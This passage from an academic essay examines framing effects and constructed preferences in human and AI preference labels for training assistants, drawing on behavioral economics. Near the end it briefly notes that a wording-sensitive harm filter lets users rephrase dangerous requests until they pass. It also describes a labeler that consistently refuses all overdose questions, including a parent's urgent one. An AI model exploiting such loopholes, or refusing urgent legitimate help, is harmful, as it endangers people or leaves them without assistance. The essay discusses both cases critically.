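Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. In some energy markets, companies sell the same product under different tariffs, and many customers fail to choose the cheapest supplier. Since almost everyone prefers to pay less for the same thing, an economist can call this an error without imposing much on customers. The reply is persuasive where answers can be ranked this way, as they can for a factual question. But there is no such ranking between encouraging the aspiring novelist and advising financial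 caution, so a developer has to decide which answer is right before calling the other an error.

### Preferences that people build while answering

Both sides have so far assumed that annotators already had preferences, which the effects then distorted. Fischhoff (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argues that people cannot know what they want in every situation and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. An annotator may firmly value both honesty and kindness but have no view on which of two replies to a bereaved user is better until asked. A more radical constructivist would say that there are no underlying values either. On both views, annotators will often have no prior preference between two responses for a label to match.

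Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring constructed preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the researcher helps build a set of values instead of uncovering an existing one. They propose a "building code" of guidelines to protect against faults in that construction.

If annotators build their preferences as they answer, a quick forced choice between A and B would be a poor way to help them do it. A better procedure might ask them to consider both the user's finances and the user's need for encouragement, show them more than one wording, give them time and let them say that they have no preference. An AI system could help by pointing out something they had overlooked, but its own label, however consistent, would not be a preference that any annotator had built.

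But whoever designs the procedure influences the result. In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to compare routes in the delivery game using a particular formula, and the participants' choices then followed it closely. In a follow-up where people had to apply the training to a new domain, their choices no longer followed the formula, possibly because the task had tired them. The researchers had taught everyone the goal and kept it fixed, so they could reasonably say that the training changed only how participants expressed their preferences. Nobody has taught annotators what to want from a chatbot, so a developer who trains them cannot easily tell whether the training has helped them express their values or given them new ones.

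Good procedures can also produce different results. Two careful interviews, one that starts with money and one that starts with the user's ambitions, might lead the same annotator to different choices. A constructivist cannot decide between those choices by asking which one matches an underlying preference. But Payne and colleagues say that the code must depend on the purpose of the measurement, which at least gives a developer a criterion for choosing a procedure.

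### Purified preferences

Many behavioral economists still look for an underlying preference when a person's choices are inconsistent. They treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this approach "preference purification." The judgment that an annotator would keep after ideal reflection is a purified preference in this sense. Someone who regards a consistent AI labeler as an improved version of the annotators relies on much the same idea.

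Infante and colleagues test the idea with a thought experiment. Joe chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same tastes and feelings as Joe but unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning ability and willpower. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but his values may not determine how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If they don't, he still feels drawn to whichever item is more prominent, and he can take it without breaking any principle of sound reasoning. In that case, the effect of position on his choice is not an error that better reasoning would correct.

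If rationality required a person to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner could adopt an arbitrary ranking, but Infante and colleagues point out that this ranking would hardly count as Joe's. They conclude that purification depends on each person having an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, which a surrounding psychological shell distorts. They find no psychological basis for believing in such an agent.

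Defenders of purification reply that they can define purified preferences as the ones a person would have if their attitudes were consistent. These preferences need not already exist in the mind, so the definition requires no inner agent. In easy cases this works well. If someone cares about their health and regrets every sugar binge, we can infer without any theory of what goes on inside their head that they would choose fruit over sweets.

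Thoma finds this version more plausible, and grants for the sake of argument that rational people must have consistent preferences. But there can be several ways to become consistent. Imagine someone choosing between a small flat near work and a large one near nature. After a bad commute they choose the first, and after seeing pictures of the countryside at the estate agent's they choose the second. To be consistent, they must settle on a ranking, but the need for consistency and their own attitudes might not determine which one. Thoma calls it a fallacy to conclude that, because people ought to have precise preferences, an economist can measure their welfare precisely before they have formed them.

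If an economist picks a ranking for people, the ranking can reflect the economist's own values. Thoma observes that well-known work on nudging tends to assume that people really prefer the healthier option, and that one method for correcting choices between gambles imposes a neutral attitude to risk. An AI labeler's habits could influence its labels in the same way. A model trained to be cautious might consistently choose the response about savings, and a developer could mistake this for what annotators would choose if they thought harder. There may be good reasons to favor caution, but the labels would then reflect those reasons as well as the annotators' interests. Thoma wants anyone who makes such a choice in welfare economics to make it openly and under democratic control.

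Infante and colleagues' argument applies to conflicts that remain once people have all the facts. It fits poorly where annotators missed something, such as a wrong painkiller dose, because closer attention would settle those cases. Nobody has measured what share of the framing effects in preference labels comes from each kind of case.

### Keeping only the choices that never change

Bernheim and Rangel propose a criterion for ranking options without making claims about hidden preferences. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Where the person's choices conflict, the criterion leaves the options unranked. They show that no other criterion can rank more pairs of options without overruling some of the person's choices.

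They also prove that these verdicts cannot form a cycle. Suppose someone unambiguously chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Offered all three, they could not choose A with C available, B with A available, or C with B available. They would have to choose nothing, but the proof assumes that people always choose something. The proof also relies on a choice among all three options. A labeling project that shows only pairs never collects that choice, so its labels could form a cycle even if changing the order or wording never reversed a verdict.

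To apply the criterion to labels, a developer would have each annotator judge a pair in both orders and under several wordings, and record a preference only if the annotator chose the same response every time. An annotator who picked B as "more supportive" and A as "more useful" would contribute no label for that pair. The developer would then respect people's answers without training on their reactions to a word, and no one else would decide the pairs on which an annotator's own answers conflicted.

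The drawback of adding wordings is that they can only reduce the number of usable pairs. If each of ten new wordings reversed an independent 5% of the remaining verdicts, about 60% of the pairs would still be usable. In practice, reversals would probably occur mostly in close calls, so later wordings would remove fewer pairs. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if we counted every conceivable choice situation, people's choices might be so inconsistent that they would be almost useless as a guide. They therefore allow analysts to leave out situations that confuse or manipulate people.

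Choices alone do not show which situations to leave out when inferring someone's preferences. In one example, a person chooses x over y on the day itself but y over x a day earlier. One analyst trusts the earlier choice because the person made it at a distance from temptation, while another trusts the later one on the grounds that people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment. Analysts could likewise disagree about whether to trust annotators' first reactions or their second thoughts.

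A standard reward model would also rank pairs that the criterion leaves undecided. Suppose an annotator always chooses A over B and B over C, but the choice between A and C depends on the wording. The criterion allows this because its verdicts need not be transitive. A reward model trained only on the two clear pairs would still score A above C, and by more than it scores A above B or B above C, because score differences add up in the Bradley-Terry formula.

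### Standards instead of preferences

Some formats can leave a pair of responses unranked. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, mention scores that cover a range. If one response scores 3 to 5 and another 4 to 6, the ranges overlap and neither has to rank first. They argue more broadly that preferences are the wrong target for alignment in any format.

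A preference records that one option is better than another but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct preferences from reasons and values such as honesty or helpfulness. They suggest modeling a decision as a process in which a person evaluates the options on each value, weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and then chooses. In the novelist example, annotators might agree under every wording that B is warmer and A more informative, and change only how much weight they give to each quality. Separate ratings for warmth and information could then be stable even when the overall choice is not, but order and anchoring can affect ratings too.

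Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards that fit each system's social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. They also object that current methods confuse whether a response meets a particular norm with which response someone prefers overall. If they are right, developers should want labels that match a standard, and should remove any framing, order or anchoring effect that interferes with applying it.

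People still have to apply the standard, though, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that judging helpfulness involves working out what someone is trying to achieve. People also have to agree on the standard, in meetings and surveys where someone chooses the wording and the order of the agenda. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their doubts to the principles behind constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges responses against written principles. Still, people can read a written standard and object to it, which is one clear advantage over thousands of quick comparisons.

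Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly accept the idea of improved preferences. They suggest treating many biases as the result of a sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions people made after longer deliberation. This is close to purification, but they accept that people sometimes cannot rank two options at all, so they need not assume that enough deliberation would tell SuperReasoner whether to have the cake.

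### Whether an AI labeler can be free of frames

Every AI labeler works from a prompt that someone has to word. A labeler that ignored wording completely would be useless, because it would give the same verdict whether the developer asked for the more concise response or the more thorough one. Being free of framing effects can therefore only mean giving the same verdict under wordings that someone considers equivalent.

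Deciding what counts as equivalent is hard. Infante and colleagues quote Michael Bacharach, who wrote about frames in decision theory, as saying that "there are no unproblematically given 'same things.'" Joe may think of "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as two different options, and his choices look inconsistent only to an observer who counts them as one. Similarly, a labeler that treats "helpful" and "useful" differently shows a framing effect only if the words mean the same thing; otherwise it is following instructions. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will disagree about what is equivalent, and say that their framework helps to locate the disagreement. A labeling project could get a similar benefit by publishing the wordings it treats as equivalent.

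Written principles leave room for interpretation too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that human annotators have considerable discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and that their judgments often differ. A single AI labeler may apply one interpretation to the whole dataset, and that interpretation depends on its training as well as its prompt. Its labels could be stable under rewording and still reflect a narrow definition of harm.

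On the other hand, an AI labeler's prompt is easier to examine than the circumstances of a human judgment. People bring moods, memories of the previous item and guesses about what the developer wants, and few projects record any of these. An AI labeler still has a frame, but a developer can change part of it by rerunning the dataset under another principle and seeing which verdicts change.

### Predicting surveys, training assistants and judging harm

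Payne and colleagues distinguish measurement for prediction from measurement for design, and the case for removing the effects similarly depends on how the labels are used. A model that predicts survey results should keep human effects. For the disease problem, a simulated sample without the framing effect might give 47% under both wordings and miss each human result (72% and 22%) by 25 points. The digital twins that gave the correct number of African countries failed in this way. The simulation should reproduce only the effects that people show with the survey's own wording and order, because reacting to prompt details that no human respondent saw makes the prediction worse.

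Labels used to train an assistant should usually be free of the effects of response position and arbitrary anchors, because users never see the labeling task. Matching people's immediate answers can also be the wrong aim. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time, and that a tutor could learn to reward whichever styles of reasoning the annotation interface happened to favor. In both cases, labels that people gave after reflection would be a better target, though they cost more.

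If a labeler's verdict reverses when the wording changes, a developer can record a tie instead of choosing a winner. The reversal may also mean that the right response depends on the user. In that case, an assistant could ask the aspiring novelist whether they want encouragement or a look at their finances, so no labeler has to decide in advance.

When labelers judge harm, the wording of the request matters as well as the wording of the question they are asked. If the verdict depends on how a request is worded, users can rephrase a dangerous request until it passes. An AI labeler that copied the annotator who scored the two nuclear reactor requests 100 and 0 would help build that loophole into the filter. Ghafouri and colleagues make the related point that a content moderation model could learn its annotators' sensitivity to wording instead of a stable public standard.

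Developers cannot determine from consistency alone how strict the standard should be. A labeler could reject every question about medication overdoses, including one from a parent whose child has just swallowed some pills, and still be consistent. Deciding how much risk to accept to help such users involves a trade-off between values, and people's answers may well change with the wording of the question. Developers therefore have reason to ask people where to set the threshold, using several wordings and giving them time to think, even if an AI labeler then applies it to each request.
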